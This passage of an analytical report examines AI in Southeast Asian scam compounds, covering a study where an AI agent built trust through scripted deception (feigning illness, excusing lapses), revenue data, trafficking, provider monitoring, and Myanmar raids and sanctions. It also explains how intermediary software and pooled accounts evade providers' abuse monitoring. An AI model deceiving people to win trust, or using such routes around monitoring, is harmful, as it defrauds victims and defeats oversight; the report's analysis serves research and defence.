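Gressel and colleagues also tested whether AI is better than people at winning trust, in an experiment that WIRED's *AI Scammers Are Better at Building Trust Than Humans* (2026) dates to early 2025. The researchers told volunteers that the study was about how people form relationships online. Each volunteer messaged two partners on WhatsApp for seven days, spending at least 15 minutes a day with each. The volunteers didn't know that one partner was a person and the other was an AI agent, a program that uses language models to carry out a task by itself. The conversations were platonic and used only text. Of the 32 people who began the main study, 10 dropped out, leaving 14 women and 8 men from 12 countries, most with university degrees.

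Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the agent's messages, and GPT-4o summarised the chats so that the agent could refer back to earlier days. An ordinary chatbot answers at once in long, tidy paragraphs and never writes first, so other parts of the program split replies into short bursts, added typos and delays, and sent a light message if the volunteer went quiet. The agent played a software engineer from Mumbai or a social media consultant from Delhi, and its seven-day plan drew on scammers' playbooks. On the fourth day it pretended to be ill to win sympathy. The human partners played similar characters, followed the same general approach and had six hours of training.

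On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless phone app. The AI persuaded 46% of the volunteers (about ten people), and the human partners persuaded 18% (about four). In questionnaires, the volunteers also reported more trust in the AI overall (p = 0.007). If the two partners were equally trusted, chance would produce a gap this large about 7 times in 1,000. The AI's lead was clearest on emotional trust. It also scored higher on reliability and on a scale designed for online settings, but chance could more easily explain those gaps.

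The gap in installations is less certain than the gap in trust because it is a difference of six people. Its statistical significance depends on how many volunteers installed both apps. If all four who installed the human partner's app also installed the AI's, a standard test for paired answers gives p = 0.03. If none of them did, it gives p = 0.18, which most researchers would call inconclusive.

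The human partners also recommended a puzzle app, while the AI recommended a productivity app that its character had claimed, two days earlier, to have helped a friend improve. A volunteer might well do a small favour for someone's project but ignore a suggested game, so some of the gap may have come from the difference in requests.

Installing an app resembles a real step in the fraud, since some targets have to install a fake trading app before they can deposit anything, but it costs nothing. The partners had also introduced themselves as part of the study team, so the volunteers had good reason to think the request was safe. Colocousis had no such assurance and lost about $400,000. Gressel and colleagues acknowledge that their 46% does not predict financial losses. Accounting Today's *Study finds bots 2.5x more effective scammers than humans* nevertheless presents the result as a finding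 about scamming, although neither partner asked anyone for money.

The human partners are also an imperfect stand-in for scam workers. They took part as one of their regular duties at a university, and Gressel and colleagues think that real scammers, with months of practice and the threat of punishment, might do better. But real scammers may also have less time for each person. The volunteers sent 70% to 80% of their messages to the AI, and one praised it as a very good listener. Its advantage probably came in large part from constant, patient attention, which a worker with 100 chats open can't give.

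The experiment compared an AI with people who had no help from AI. Many workers in the compounds already have such help, and the experiment didn't test whether an agent alone does better than a worker with KT or ChatGPT, which a gang would want to know before replacing its workers.

The agent sometimes forgot a volunteer's name or introduced itself twice, then successfully excused the mistake by claiming to be forgetful. Newer models have since replaced both of the models it used, and a current one would probably make fewer such mistakes. When the researchers revealed that one partner was an AI, 20 of the 22 volunteers correctly picked which one. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight. It could also mean that people can recognise an AI once they think to look for one, in which case agents like this will work less well as the public learns about them.

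### Why scams linked to AI vendors earn more

Jacqueline Burns Koven, who heads cyber threat intelligence at the blockchain analysis company Chainalysis, gave the US Senate Committee on Aging figures on real money (*Written Testimony of Jacqueline Burns Koven*, 2026). Chainalysis looked for cryptocurrency links between scam operations and Chinese vendors of face-swap software, deepfakes and language models, then compared the operations that had such links with those that didn't.

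| Measure | Visible link to an AI vendor | No visible link | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average revenue per operation | $3.2 million | $719,000 | 4.5 |
| Median revenue per day | $4,838 | $518 | 9.3 |
| Average transfers per day | 35.1 | 3.89 | 9.0 |

Chainalysis compared different operations and did not follow any of them from before it bought AI tools to afterwards. Its figures therefore don't show that AI helps the same operation reach more people and convert more of them, which is how The Next Web's *Crypto impersonation scams grew 1,400% as AI supercharged fraud* interprets them. Larger gangs are likely to buy more tools of every kind, and they are more likely to have a manager who shops for software. If a gang of 90 workers and a gang of 20 earn the same amount per worker, the larger one takes in 4.5 times as much. Chainalysis could therefore find the same gap even if AI had no effect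 on earnings.

Other figures in the testimony suggest that this kind of selection is strong. Scams that used phishing kits, which are ready-made packages for building fake websites, were 688 times more effective in dollar terms than regular scams. Those that bought social media accounts in bulk were 238 times more effective. Buying accounts can't plausibly multiply a gang's income by 238, so the regular scams must include a great many tiny or failed ones, and anyone who pays for professional supplies will look very successful by comparison.

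Burns Koven takes the higher revenue as a sign that AI is making the larger scams more persuasive. But revenue and the number of transfers are both about nine times higher for the linked operations, so the amount per transfer is nearly the same, at roughly $138 with a link and $133 without. These amounts are crude because they come from dividing a median by an average. More transfers of the same size could mean that AI persuaded a larger share of targets to pay, or that the operations hired more workers.

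The comparison could also hide a real effect of AI, because the group with no visible link to an AI vendor must include many AI users. Burns Koven notes that many scammers buy AI tools through ordinary payment channels, and a worker with a free ChatGPT account makes no payment at all. The comparison is also likely to err in the other direction, because a gang that makes thousands of transfers gives analysts more chances to find one that leads to a vendor. Given these data, AI's true effect on a gang's income could be well above the 4.5-fold gap, well below it, or zero.

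### Separating AI from workers, scripts and payments

*The Industrialization of Messaging Scams in the LLM Era*, by Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, concludes from an investigation among insiders that language models are increasing both the scale and the quality of messaging scams. Insiders can see that they are handling more chats, but they are less able to judge whether better messages bring in more money, because a gang's income can also rise when it adds workers, improves its script or makes it easier for targets to pay.

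The gangs' own records could separate these causes. Suppose a gang with 100 workers takes in $1 million a month, then buys translation software and takes in $2 million. If it now has 200 workers, each still brings in $10,000 a month, and the software may have added nothing. If it still has 100, comparing records from before and after the purchase could show which stage of the fraud improved. The relevant figures are how many of every 1,000 people contacted replied, how many reached the handover to senior staff and how many made a deposit.

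Each cause should leave a different pattern. Translation should help most with targets whose languages the workers don't speak. A better script should also help with targets who share a language with the worker. Easier payment should mainly affect the last step, where a larger share of the people who try to deposit money would succeed. The program Huber demonstrated tracks the stages of each fraud, so a seized copy of its database might hold much of what investigators need.

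The cleanest test would compare teams within one gang that started using AI at different times but kept the same script and hours. Some gangs may have tried something like this, because Gressel and colleagues heard of small trials in which one worker used AI to answer several targets at once, but no results have become public.

Interruptions to scam software could also help show its effect. TRM Labs had linked four scam networks to 007TG before 007TG closed in December 2025. If the networks' income then fell further than that of similar gangs using other software, 007TG had probably been raising their income. If their income didn't fall, the result would be hard to interpret, because they could have switched to a rival product within days. Tudou Guarantee also collapsed at about the same time, which complicates the comparison because it may have hurt some gangs more than others.

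### How much of the work AI could take over

Gressel and colleagues write that 87% of scam labour consists of routine conversation that AI could readily take over. The figure is the share of staff in one Myanmar division who made contact with targets and built trust, roughly 260 of about 300 people. The other 40 or so handled the final stage, management, money laundering and technical work. The claim that AI could do the 260 workers' jobs is the researchers' own judgement. Other compounds may have a different mix of jobs, though 127 of the 145 insiders described systematic handovers.

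AI already does part of this work. All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onwards reported using ChatGPT daily. Workers pasted in rough drafts for polishing, messages for translation, or a target's whole chat history for a suggested reply. Their bosses told them to avoid Chinese models for fear of government surveillance. Most of this use seems to have been through ordinary consumer accounts, with only early trials of APIs. Okindo similarly told Reuters that hundreds of forced labourers sat in his room and that many used the free version of ChatGPT, according to Insurance Journal. Across the region, direct use of the chatbot may be at least as common as software like KT. But the 34 insiders aren't a random sample, because the researchers found them through charities, survivor networks and their own contacts.

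None of the insiders described a compound that had automated the trust-building stage or the whole fraud. But Ling Li, who studies the compounds, told Ang (2025) for *AI may replace people in Southeast Asia’s scam complexes* that AI already writes and sends the first messages in some centres. She co-wrote *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, so she is probably drawing on largely the same interviews.

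Evidence from 2026 still shows people doing the work. Huber said in August that the tools he had found do not automate attacks but "help some poor person do the scamming", Witts reports. One of them, Editone, combines a target's profile with a false persona to produce more convincing replies, and can also clone voices. The Cambodian network that OpenAI banned still had workers, and kept notes on their debts and fines. Its own messages suggest that, even with ChatGPT's help, it dealt with only hundreds of targets, according to Help Net Security. No public evidence shows a pig-butchering operation running without people, but one could go unnoticed for some time because it would have no captives to escape and describe it.

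The technology for long automated chats already exists. Chatterbox keeps up conversations with scammers, and the agent in the experiment sustained a false identity for a week. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues in 2024 and 2025 that the main barrier to automation was cost, because trafficked labour was cheaper than API use. API prices have been falling, but a gang that replaced its captives with software would lose the ransoms they bring in.

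Some parts of the fraud will probably need people for longer. One is the video call, which convinced Colocousis that Eliza was real. The insiders described brief calls with face-swapping software as routine, but somebody usually still sits in front of the camera. Senior staff take over when it is time to get the money, because one clumsy reply can waste weeks of work. They have to notice when a target hesitates and answer each objection. Others run the fake trading platform and launder the proceeds.

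Gressel and colleagues expect people to keep handling the final stage. That would do little to preserve demand for captives, because only about 40 of the 300 people in the Myanmar division worked on that stage, in management or on the technical side. A gang could keep those specialists and still replace most of its workforce with AI.

### Whether trafficking would grow or shrink

Ari Redbord, who leads policy at TRM Labs, told the Associated Press that in the future "maybe you don't need human scammers anymore," but he gave no date. He imagines up to millions of AI agents working without food or sleep. If he is right, a division like the one in Myanmar could lose about 260 of its 300 jobs, and traffickers would have much less reason to lure people like Koorimannil across the Moei River.

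So far AI may have made the fraud more dependent on forced workers. Because translation software means workers no longer need to know their targets' languages, recruiters can look for workers wherever people are poorest or easiest to deceive. Di Girolamo argues that this has widened the pool of people whom compounds can use.

AI also makes fake job advertisements more convincing, according to Stephanie Baroud, who analyses human trafficking at Interpol. She says in The Straits Times' *AI helps scam centres evade crackdown in Asia, dupe more victims* that mistakes used to give the advertisements away, but a few prompts now produce a realistic one within seconds.

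AI could first increase a gang's demand for forced workers and later reduce it. While the software still needs an operator, it increases how much each worker brings in. If that amount doubles and his food and guards cost the same, the gang has good reason to want more workers, as long as it can find more targets. Once the software can do the job alone, the gang has no financial reason to keep workers except to collect ransom.

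But AI did not create this trade in people. The UN's estimate of the number of captives in Myanmar dates from 2023, and Gressel and colleagues found that language models became the main tool for writing messages in 2024. AI translation may since have changed who is trafficked more than how many. Anti-trafficking groups could check this by tracking the languages and nationalities of freed workers each year and comparing any changes with the dates when their compounds began using AI translation.

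Baroud also doubts that automation would end trafficking. She told Ang that criminal networks would use their established routes for other purposes. Many governments began pressing Cambodia, Myanmar and Thailand after their own citizens were kidnapped or killed. Li worries that if fewer of their people are in danger, these governments may stop fighting the fraud even though it continues. Police would also find fewer informants inside the compounds.

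## What OpenAI and Google can detect and stop

OpenAI and Google told AP that they have robust programmes to stop scammers from abusing their tools. After AP shared information from its investigation, OpenAI identified and banned three accounts that had used its models to support online scams.

The effect of those bans depends on who held the accounts, which neither OpenAI nor AP has made public. If they belonged to three workers, the bans hardly mattered. If one belonged to a software vendor, OpenAI may have interrupted service for everyone who used that vendor's product. The second case is quite possible, because Kolobrodova wrote that the investigation led OpenAI to cut off one scam tool.

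AP reported no similar bans by Google. Google took part in the American operation against Southeast Asian scam networks in May 2026, but AP lists no AI accounts among the results, only social media and email accounts, internet traffic, satellite terminals and servers.

### The companies' rules

The version of OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) that took effect on 20 November prohibits "deceit, fraud, scams, spam, or impersonation". Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* prohibits "Frauds, scams, or other deceptive actions". Posing as Ella to defraud people would violate both policies, whether Koorimannil typed into a chatbot himself or his software sent the request.

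Enforcing the rules is harder when people use a model through another company's software. OpenAI's 2025 services agreement lets API customers build its models into applications they offer to others. Ordinary translation apps and customer service programs depend on this permission. OpenAI used to check such applications more closely, and required developers to register them until November 2022. After that, it relied on a mix of automated and manual monitoring.

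OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) brought back a limited form of prior approval. A business must now get permission before giving others direct access to OpenAI's models, but an application that only uses the models to power its own features is exempt. KT's translation and SCRM Champion's reply assistant both look like such features, so the new rule would probably miss the software on Koorimannil's screen. CloudSeven, which let users choose the exact model version, comes closer to providing direct access. Even if the rule did apply to KT, its anonymous developers seem unlikely to volunteer for a review.

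### What reaches the provider

OpenAI can learn a lot about a scam when the scammer uses his own ChatGPT account. OpenAI's *Operation “Wrong Number”* (2025) describes the Cambodian network that offered people money for liking social media posts. Its users typically had ChatGPT translate incoming messages into Chinese and their Chinese replies back, so OpenAI could read both sides of the conversation in order. The same supposed employers, including Hyesung Advertising and Lightning Shared Scooter Co, repeatedly appeared in different chats. The network offered more than $5 for a single TikTok like, while some online sellers charge less than $10 for a thousand.

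Even in that case, OpenAI saw only what users put into ChatGPT. The routine first messages on WhatsApp and Telegram did not seem to come from its models, and the company found it difficult to measure the network's reach.

The provider may receive much less information when a worker uses intermediary software. Suppose Koorimannil writes "I was thinking about you at lunch" to the pastry chef in Turkey, and KT uses ChatGPT to translate it. KT needs to send only that sentence and an instruction to translate it into Turkish. The request arrives under the software maker's API key, a code that identifies the customer to bill. It doesn't have to include Koorimannil's name, the chef's telephone number, Ella's photographs or the previous message. The chef's wife could have written the same sentence, so no filter could identify it as part of a fraud from that request alone.

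Other features have to send more.

| Feature | What the software must send | What the provider could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | One message and the language wanted | Almost nothing from a single request |
| Roleplay chatbot | Notes on the character and a question | An invented identity, though sales staff also rehearse roles |
| Automatic replies | Enough of the conversation to answer it | The courtship and any talk of investing |
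| Mood analysis | The target's messages | Someone is tracking a stranger's feelings |

Nobody has published the requests that KT or SCRM Champion sent, so the table is an inference from what each feature needs to work. If the table is right, a gang that automates more of the fraud also exposes more of it to the AI company, because an agent that runs a whole courtship has to receive the entire conversation. Fully automated fraud could therefore be easier to detect than current fraud, as long as it uses a model that a company hosts.

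An API key also gathers all of a vendor's traffic in one place. If KT translated one message for each of Koorimannil's 50,000 targets, he would have generated 50,000 requests in a month, and 1,000 workers like him would have generated 50 million. A provider that examined a random thousand of those might find endearments in dozens of languages, mixed with advice about gold and cryptocurrency. A phone-case exporter's requests would mostly concern prices, sizes and delivery dates. A dating app's would also contain endearments, but presumably far less investment advice.

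Google's monitoring of the Gemini API could allow this sort of check. According to Google's *Abuse monitoring*, automated systems scan API use for violations, and employees may review a project that consistently looks suspicious. Google keeps prompts, context and the model's answers for 55 days, which would cover all of a four-day courtship but less than half of a four-month one.

The examples of violations Google gives there are hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit content and dangerous content. Fraud also breaks Google's rules, but a filter for those four categories may not catch a friendly message to a target. When Google finds a violation, it may email the customer, limit or suspend access, or, as a last resort, close the account.

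### The network that OpenAI caught

OpenAI reported on 31 July 2026 that its investigation of the Cambodian network whose managers kept notes on workers' debts began with a lead from WhatsApp. OpenAI can read what its users type but usually can't see who receives the result. WhatsApp can see when an account is writing to many strangers, and it receives complaints from them, though it can't read encrypted messages.

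In the accounts, OpenAI found dating personas that led targets towards fake investments in cryptocurrency and gold. Users translated and generated messages that told targets to keep the conversations secret. Some posed as police and demanded payment of invented fines. After persuading targets to pay, the scammers asked them for screenshots of the transfers.

The same accounts held the staff records, the job advertisements and the conversations about detention and escape. An affectionate message proves little on its own, but it is much more suspicious when it comes from a network that also forges passports and fines its staff. OpenAI had all this evidence because the network used ChatGPT for so much of its business. If the workers had sent their messages through KT, OpenAI might have received the translations without the staff records.

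OpenAI banned the accounts but did not publish how many. It also gave information to other companies and the authorities, and took steps to make it harder for the network to return. It judged that the network was very likely in Cambodia, and likely in Poipet. It could not verify users' statements that individual targets had lost thousands of dollars, and the total losses are unknown.

OpenAI could not tell how many of the users were captives. Its report mentions no rescues or arrests. Losing access to ChatGPT probably did little to help anyone held in Poipet, because they would still have had a quota to meet.

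Outsiders played a large part in the cases OpenAI has made public. Information from AP led to the three bans, and a lead from WhatsApp exposed the Cambodian network. In the 2025 case, the scammers happened to text an OpenAI investigator. This suggests that OpenAI's monitoring can miss scam networks until someone points them out. But published cases are a poor sample, because the company has little reason to write about every account its filters close automatically.

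OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times more often than scammers use it for scams. It also said people get such help millions of times a month. If that means at least two million, the estimate implies half a million or more scam uses a month. OpenAI can count only the scam uses it recognises, and single sentences translated for KT would be among the hardest to recognise. The comparison also doesn't measure harm, since a victim can lose a house to one successful fraud, while a correct warning may concern a text that the person would have ignored anyway.

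### Google's lawsuit over Gemini

The closest case Google has made public involves phishing rather than pig-butchering. In June 2026 it sued Outsider Enterprise, a China-based network that sold phishing kits to other criminals over Telegram. Phishing sites imitate real ones to steal passwords and payment details. Help Net Security's *Google sues China-based scammers over Gemini AI abuse* (2026) reports that members of the network used Gemini to help write the code for such sites. Google called the case its first lawsuit over abuse of Gemini.

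The network used AI to create 131 kits, according to The Indian Express' *Google says Chinese cybercrime group used its AI in scams*. In two weeks in May, it sent Android users 2.5 million messages with links to its sites, which imitated the US Postal Service and New York's road-toll system, among others. Google estimated that the network affected hundreds of thousands of people and cost them millions of dollars. That is probably tens of dollars each, compared with the $800,000 Simon lost. Nothing in these accounts connects Outsider Enterprise with romance fraud or a scam compound.

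Outsider Enterprise resembles 007TG in that both supplied tools to other people. Closing a supplier's AI accounts leaves its existing websites and customers in place. Google therefore asked the court for a restraining order so that it and law enforcement could work to shut down the whole network.

The lawsuit reveals little about how well Google monitors Gemini. Engadget's *Google sues Chinese scammers using Gemini AI for fraud* reports that Google did not disclose what it had done internally about the misuse. Google's systems may have detected the group's requests, or the company may have started from the text messages and found the Gemini accounts later. Google says in general terms that it limits abuse of Gemini with classifiers (programs that sort content into categories), protections inside the model and bans on malicious accounts.

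### Tools with many suppliers

A ban by one company has less effect on software that can use several companies' models. If OpenAI closed KT's account, a worker at Tai Chang could switch to DeepL and continue the conversation with the pastry chef. KT's roleplay bot might stop working until the developers connected it to a different model.

Some services pool accounts from several AI companies. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), this can hide individual users' traffic from safety monitoring, but providers can look for signs of such services in network data.

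Bans could still matter if several companies acted at about the same time. If American and European companies all refused to serve a scam tool, its customers would have to do without AI, find a model they could run themselves, or turn to the Chinese models that some bosses avoid for fear of surveillance.

### Identity checks for API customers

Di Girolamo ends his report with several proposals for further discussion. One is that AI companies verify customers' identities before giving them API access, as banks do before opening an account.

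KT seems to have no registered company, so it would have trouble passing a serious identity check. HiSeven, the Singapore firm that probably ran 007TG, would very likely have passed. An identity check identifies the customer but doesn't show what the customer's users do with the software.

Checks would have some value even if a company like HiSeven passed them. Vendors now risk little more than losing their account. With checks, if OpenAI later found that SCRM Champion was serving scammers, it could refuse the firm and its directors a second account. Police would also have a name and address to start from.

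Identity checks would mainly burden honest developers, including students and people in countries where official documents are hard to get. Requiring full checks only above a set number of requests would spare most of them. Someone testing an app with 500 requests a month could still get a light check, while a customer who sends millions would have to prove who runs the business and describe what it sells. OpenAI could also apply its new approval process to these large customers, even when they use the models only for a feature of their software.

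### Monitoring translation

Di Girolamo also suggests that developers of translation software track the volume and origin of requests to detect activity that looks like a scam operation. Translation is the main use of AI in the compounds, but neither volume nor origin alone identifies a scam. A hotel-booking site or an online marketplace may translate far more messages than KT does. The origin may also be misleading, because requests sent through a vendor's server reach the AI company from the server's address rather than from Myanmar.

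A few offenders are also hard to pick out among many lawful customers. Suppose that 10,000 API customers translate in bulk and 20 of them serve scammers (these numbers are invented). A test that catches 18 of the 20 and wrongly flags 2% of the others would flag about 218 customers, of whom only one in 12 would be serving scammers. Banning them all would cut off about 200 honest businesses, including exporters of the kind that KT and 007TG publicly claimed to serve.

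The company could instead have its staff review the 218 by sampling each customer's traffic, trying the product and reading its advertisements. Di Girolamo wants law enforcement to develop formal criteria for judging whether a vendor knowingly supports scams, and AI companies could use similar ones. Reviewers would quickly clear a translation program for hotels, but they would have more questions about a program that an unregistered company sells on Telegram with fake testimonials.

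A vendor may also have both honest and criminal customers. An AI company could require the vendor to identify its users and remove the scammers, and close the vendor's account if it refused. This would protect a careful vendor's lawful customers, but it depends on the vendor telling the truth. Reviews also take staff time, and the AI company may lose a paying customer. Watchdogs told the Associated Press that technology companies have the technical capacity to do more but lack the legal, regulatory and business incentives.

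Privacy is a more serious objection, because translation requests can contain medical details, legal advice or family quarrels, and half of the text may come from someone who doesn't know that an AI company is processing it. Businesses therefore ask for limits on what providers keep. In 2025 Google Cloud logged prompts for abuse monitoring only from customers on its standard terms who did not pay by invoice, and those customers could request an exemption. Google's *Zero data retention in the Gemini Developer API* describes an arrangement in which Google stores no data.

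Internet carriers can't read encrypted traffic, but an AI model has to process text to translate it, so an automatic check need not expose the text to anyone new. The AI company could count each customer's suspicious requests, delete the text, and let employees read samples only when the count was high. It could also reserve zero retention for customers whose identity and business it had verified. A hospital could then keep its patients' messages private, but an anonymous vendor couldn't use zero retention to avoid scrutiny. Employees would still see some innocent messages, and people can reasonably disagree about how many would be too many.

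### Common abuse reports

Di Girolamo also proposes a uniform system for reporting misuse. AP and C4ADS spent months identifying the models behind two sets of tools. With a shared system, they could have sent every company concerned one report naming the software, its websites and the AI services found in its code. For CloudSeven, the report would have covered more than 20 models and providers. If the companies acted on it together, the vendor could not simply move its customers from one AI service to another.

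Di Girolamo suggests that police should require documentation of the APIs and cloud platforms built into software under investigation. An API key recovered from a seized program would be particularly useful because the AI company could use it to look up the account immediately.

Targets could contribute much less. Simon could report Emily's profile and the wallet addresses, but he could not tell whether a model had translated her messages, or whose model it was. The Indian Express reports that the FBI linked about $893 million of Americans' cybercrime losses in 2025 to AI, out of nearly $21 billion. If that figure depends on what victims noticed, it must leave out many losses from scams that used AI translation. Reports are therefore likely to come mainly from investigators, former workers and other technology companies.

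A shared system would also attract false reports. The group behind Haiwang SCRM had apparently tried to knock 007TG offline, and a vendor like that would report its competitors. Companies would have to check the evidence before banning anyone and let the accused vendor appeal. They would also need to reply within a fixed time, or the reports could sit unread.

### Models that no company can monitor

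All these measures depend on a company hosting the model. Several models on CloudSeven's list, including Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen, Google's Gemma and some of Mistral's, exist in versions that anyone can download and run on their own computers. The developers can't see requests made to downloaded copies or withdraw those copies, and a gang or vendor using one has no AI account for them to ban.

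Running a model for thousands of workers takes suitable hardware and someone who can maintain it. Many customers avoid that work by paying a hosting company to run a downloadable model, and the company can monitor them much as OpenAI and Google can. Habit also matters, since the insiders Gressel and colleagues interviewed relied on ChatGPT even though downloadable models were already available.

That preference may not last. Translating small talk doesn't require the most capable model, and a gang that has lost its accounts several times has a good reason to try another. Stricter monitoring would probably most affect small gangs and workers with ordinary chatbot accounts. A large vendor could afford to run its own model, and stopping its software would then require targeting its payments, servers or sellers.

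## Raids, sanctions and legal duties

Closing an AI account or disconnecting a Starlink dish leaves the compound standing and its bosses free. Governments have demolished compound buildings, frozen the assets of the militias that guard the compounds, and pressed American companies to stop the gangs from using their services. Some countries now make companies pay when they do too little to prevent fraud.

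### The raid on KK Park

On 20 October 2025, Myanmar's state media announced the raid on KK Park. Over the following weeks, soldiers demolished buildings there with explosives and heavy machinery. Kinetz (2025) reports in *Myanmar Declares a ‘Zero Tolerance’ Policy for Cyberscams* that officials said they had demolished 413 buildings by 13 December and would clear the other 222.

The Centre for Information Resilience, a London nonprofit that investigates human rights abuses, found much less destruction than officials claimed. It examined images of the first wave of demolition and counted 31 flattened buildings and at least 78 partly damaged ones, for a total of at least 109. DVB reports that the Ministry of Information had claimed 101 demolished buildings by 9 November. The totals are close enough to suggest that officials counted damaged buildings as demolished.

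Most of KK Park still looked wholly or partly intact on 4 December, though its streets were empty. The machinery had often left roofs and floors in place, and one of the centre's investigators thought someone might plan to rebuild. Eric Heintz, an analyst at International Justice Mission, told Kinetz that the damage was too serious for scammers to work there again at the same scale, but they might move elsewhere.

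The army may also have destroyed evidence. State television showed a steamroller crushing rows of computers. When Karen National Union rebels stormed Shunda Park a month later, they collected 604 mobile phones, along with computers and bank cards, and gave them to Thai investigators. A spokesman for the rebels accused the army of hiding who controlled the business. A state newspaper called such claims "astonishing" and said officials had properly collected all the evidence. The rebels have a motive to accuse the army because they are at war with it, but crushing the computers probably destroyed any evidence on them that had not been copied.

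Jason Tower, who studies the compounds at the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime, thinks the army raided KK Park to relieve American and Chinese pressure while continuing to host the scam trade. Jay Kritiya, who coordinates a network that helps trafficking victims, said a real crackdown would jail the heads of the syndicates and seize their wealth. Kinetz reports no action at KK Park that meets that standard.

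### Where the workers and compounds went

The Thai military said about 1,500 of KK Park's estimated tens of thousands of workers had left through official channels in Thailand, so most must have gone elsewhere. One Filipina told Kinetz that her company had moved dozens of staff, with their computers and Wi-Fi equipment, to a nearby compound called Huanya to restart a gold investment fraud against older American men as quickly as possible.

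More than 200 African workers went to another compound, Apollo, according to a woman trapped there. Recruiters advertised on Telegram for displaced workers, and one company offered flights to Cambodia, or a car for anyone without a passport. Device data also suggests movement between compounds, since some phones from KK Park appeared at Hpakalu in January 2026.

In its news article, AP calls the 25 sites it identified after the crackdown new, but in its methodology it describes them as having "appeared or grown significantly", so some may be older compounds that expanded.

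It is also unclear how much of this growth the raid caused. C4ADS told Kinetz that 14 of 21 known compounds in Myawaddy Township, including KK Park, had new construction during 2025. The Centre for Information Resilience writes that one site, Qingsong Park, expanded rapidly after KK Park was cleared. But it compares images from April and November, so much of the building may have come before the raid. The industry was already expanding, and the raid probably drove more workers and equipment to the growing sites.

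In 2026 the demolition crews concentrated on Shwe Kokko, where the KNA militia has its headquarters. The government announced on 6 July that it had demolished 69 buildings there. Burma News International's *Scam Operations Persist in Myanmar’s Myawaddy Despite Junta’s Staged Crackdowns* reports that residents dismissed this as a show that protected the militia's business. By November state media claimed that crews had destroyed 90% of the six-storey buildings used for fraud and gambling and 30% of the five-storey ones, but gave no totals.

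Meanwhile, Chinese nationals suspected of running scams were leaving Shwe Kokko for Payathonzu, a border town about 230 km south of Myawaddy. DVB's *Exodus in Karen State's Shwe Kokko* (2026) reports residents' claims that soldiers and members of both militias charged each suspect at least 100,000 baht (about $3,000) to pass three checkpoints. The militias have repeatedly denied protecting the scam trade. If the residents are right, some of the forces responsible for the crackdown earn money when scammers move, and so have a reason to disrupt the compounds without arresting the people who run them.

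Fighting also forces compounds to move. According to Burma News International's *Thousands of Foreign Telecom Scam Workers Relocate Amid Junta Airstrikes in Myawaddy*, thousands of foreign workers south of Myawaddy began relocating on 22 July, after government airstrikes, to the village where the DKBA militia has its headquarters. A new compound may therefore be the result of either fighting or a police operation.

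The latest large raid began in Myawaddy town on 27 November 2026. An eyewitness quoted in Karen News' *Myanmar Junta Raids Scam Compounds in Myawaddy* (2026) said troops and police raided three casinos and took about 150 people away. The official count reported by DVB is far higher, at 593 Thai and 79 Myanmar nationals at the Grand Myawaddy hotel and another 237 Thais whom patrols caught before dawn the next day. The eyewitness may have seen only one group leave. Officials described the work as online gambling as well as fraud, so the 909 detainees can't all be counted as scam workers. The eyewitness said the troops took their prisoners to a liaison office of the KNA, the militia that Washington accuses of guarding scam compounds.

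### Sanctions on the militias

The United States sanctioned the KNA, its leader, Saw Chit Thu, and two of his sons on 5 May 2025. The militia rented out land, guarded compounds and sold them utilities, according to the Treasury Department's *Treasury Sanctions Burma Warlord and Militia Tied to Cyber Scam Operations*. The sanctions freeze any property the militia has in the United States and forbid Americans to do business with it. They also apply to any company in which sanctioned people together own at least half. The Associated Press' *US Imposes Sanctions on Myanmar Ethnic Militia for ‘Facilitating Cyber Scams’* (2025) reports that the KNA denied the accusations on 6 May.

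Britain sanctioned Saw Chit Thu in 2023 and the European Union followed in 2024, but compounds protected by his militia were still expanding in late 2025.

Sanctions against the DKBA followed on 12 November 2025. The Treasury Department's *Treasury Sanctions Burma Armed Group and Companies Linked to Organized Crime* (2025) names two founders of Koorimannil's compound, Tai Chang: Sai Kyaw Hla, a DKBA brigadier general, and Trans Asia, a company in the Thai town of Mae Sot that the department calls a front for Chinese organised crime. Trans Asia also signed land leases with the KNA and others to develop KK Park, which was later raided, and Huanya, which took in workers after the raid.

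Sanctions probably hurt a company like Trans Asia more than a militia. A company in Thailand needs a bank, and banks that deal with sanctioned firms risk American penalties. A militia that collects rent and checkpoint fees in baht can largely do without American banks, though its leaders may find it harder to invest abroad.

There are few signs that the sanctions have worked. The DKBA replaced its sanctioned commander, Saw Steel, in December 2025, but nobody has shown that the sanctions were the reason. The United States sanctioned his successor, Saw Shwe Wah, on 19 November 2026, according to IANS's *US sanctions Cambodia, Myanmar scam enablers*. Washington also named the officer in charge of security at Three Pagodas Pass, the area around Payathonzu. In AFP's *US sanctions Myanmar armed group leader over scam links*, Tower calls the pass a "major expansion area" for compounds. The trade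 was therefore growing in part of the DKBA's territory a year after Washington sanctioned the group.

American losses don't reliably show whether the sanctions worked. The State Department estimates that scam centres in Southeast Asia took $18.2 billion from Americans in 2025, while the Treasury put the 2024 figure at $10 billion or more. But the sanctions on the DKBA covered only the last seven weeks of 2025, and most of the region's compounds are outside the two militias' territory. Losses might also have risen further without the sanctions.

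The sanctions may matter more to American companies. They forbid providing services to or for the benefit of a sanctioned group, and the Treasury Department's *Treasury Sanctions Cambodian Senator Kok An and Scam Center Network Defrauding Americans* warns that civil penalties can apply under strict liability, even to a company that did not know it was breaking the rules. An internet subscription for the DKBA's headquarters could therefore violate the sanctions. A subscription for a scam company that rents rooms at Tai Chang is harder to judge, because the tenant is not automatically part of the militia. Licences and exemptions may also apply, and AP found no evidence that the companies it investigated had broken the law.

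### The Scam Center Strike Force

On the day it sanctioned the DKBA, the US government announced the Scam Center Strike Force, which brings together federal prosecutors, the FBI and the Secret Service. The strike force investigates compound leaders, seizes their money and tries to cut them off from American technology.

The Scam Center Strike Force held its largest joint action with companies in Washington from 18 to 21 May 2026. According to the IRS's *Scam Center Strike Force announces results* (2026), investigators gave companies information about particular targets in Southeast Asia. The companies compared it with their own records and one another's, then closed accounts and disconnected servers that had broken their terms of service. The listed participants include Google, Meta, Microsoft, Apple and SpaceX, but not OpenAI.

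The Strike Force reported disruptions to more than 1.4 million social media and email accounts. The Hacker News (2026) lists more than 1.4 million Facebook and Instagram accounts, pages and groups, and 20,000 Microsoft accounts. The action also affected thousands of Starlink kits. AP wrote that the participants had seized terminals, but SpaceX probably disconnected most of them remotely, since they were in places where American agents can't go.

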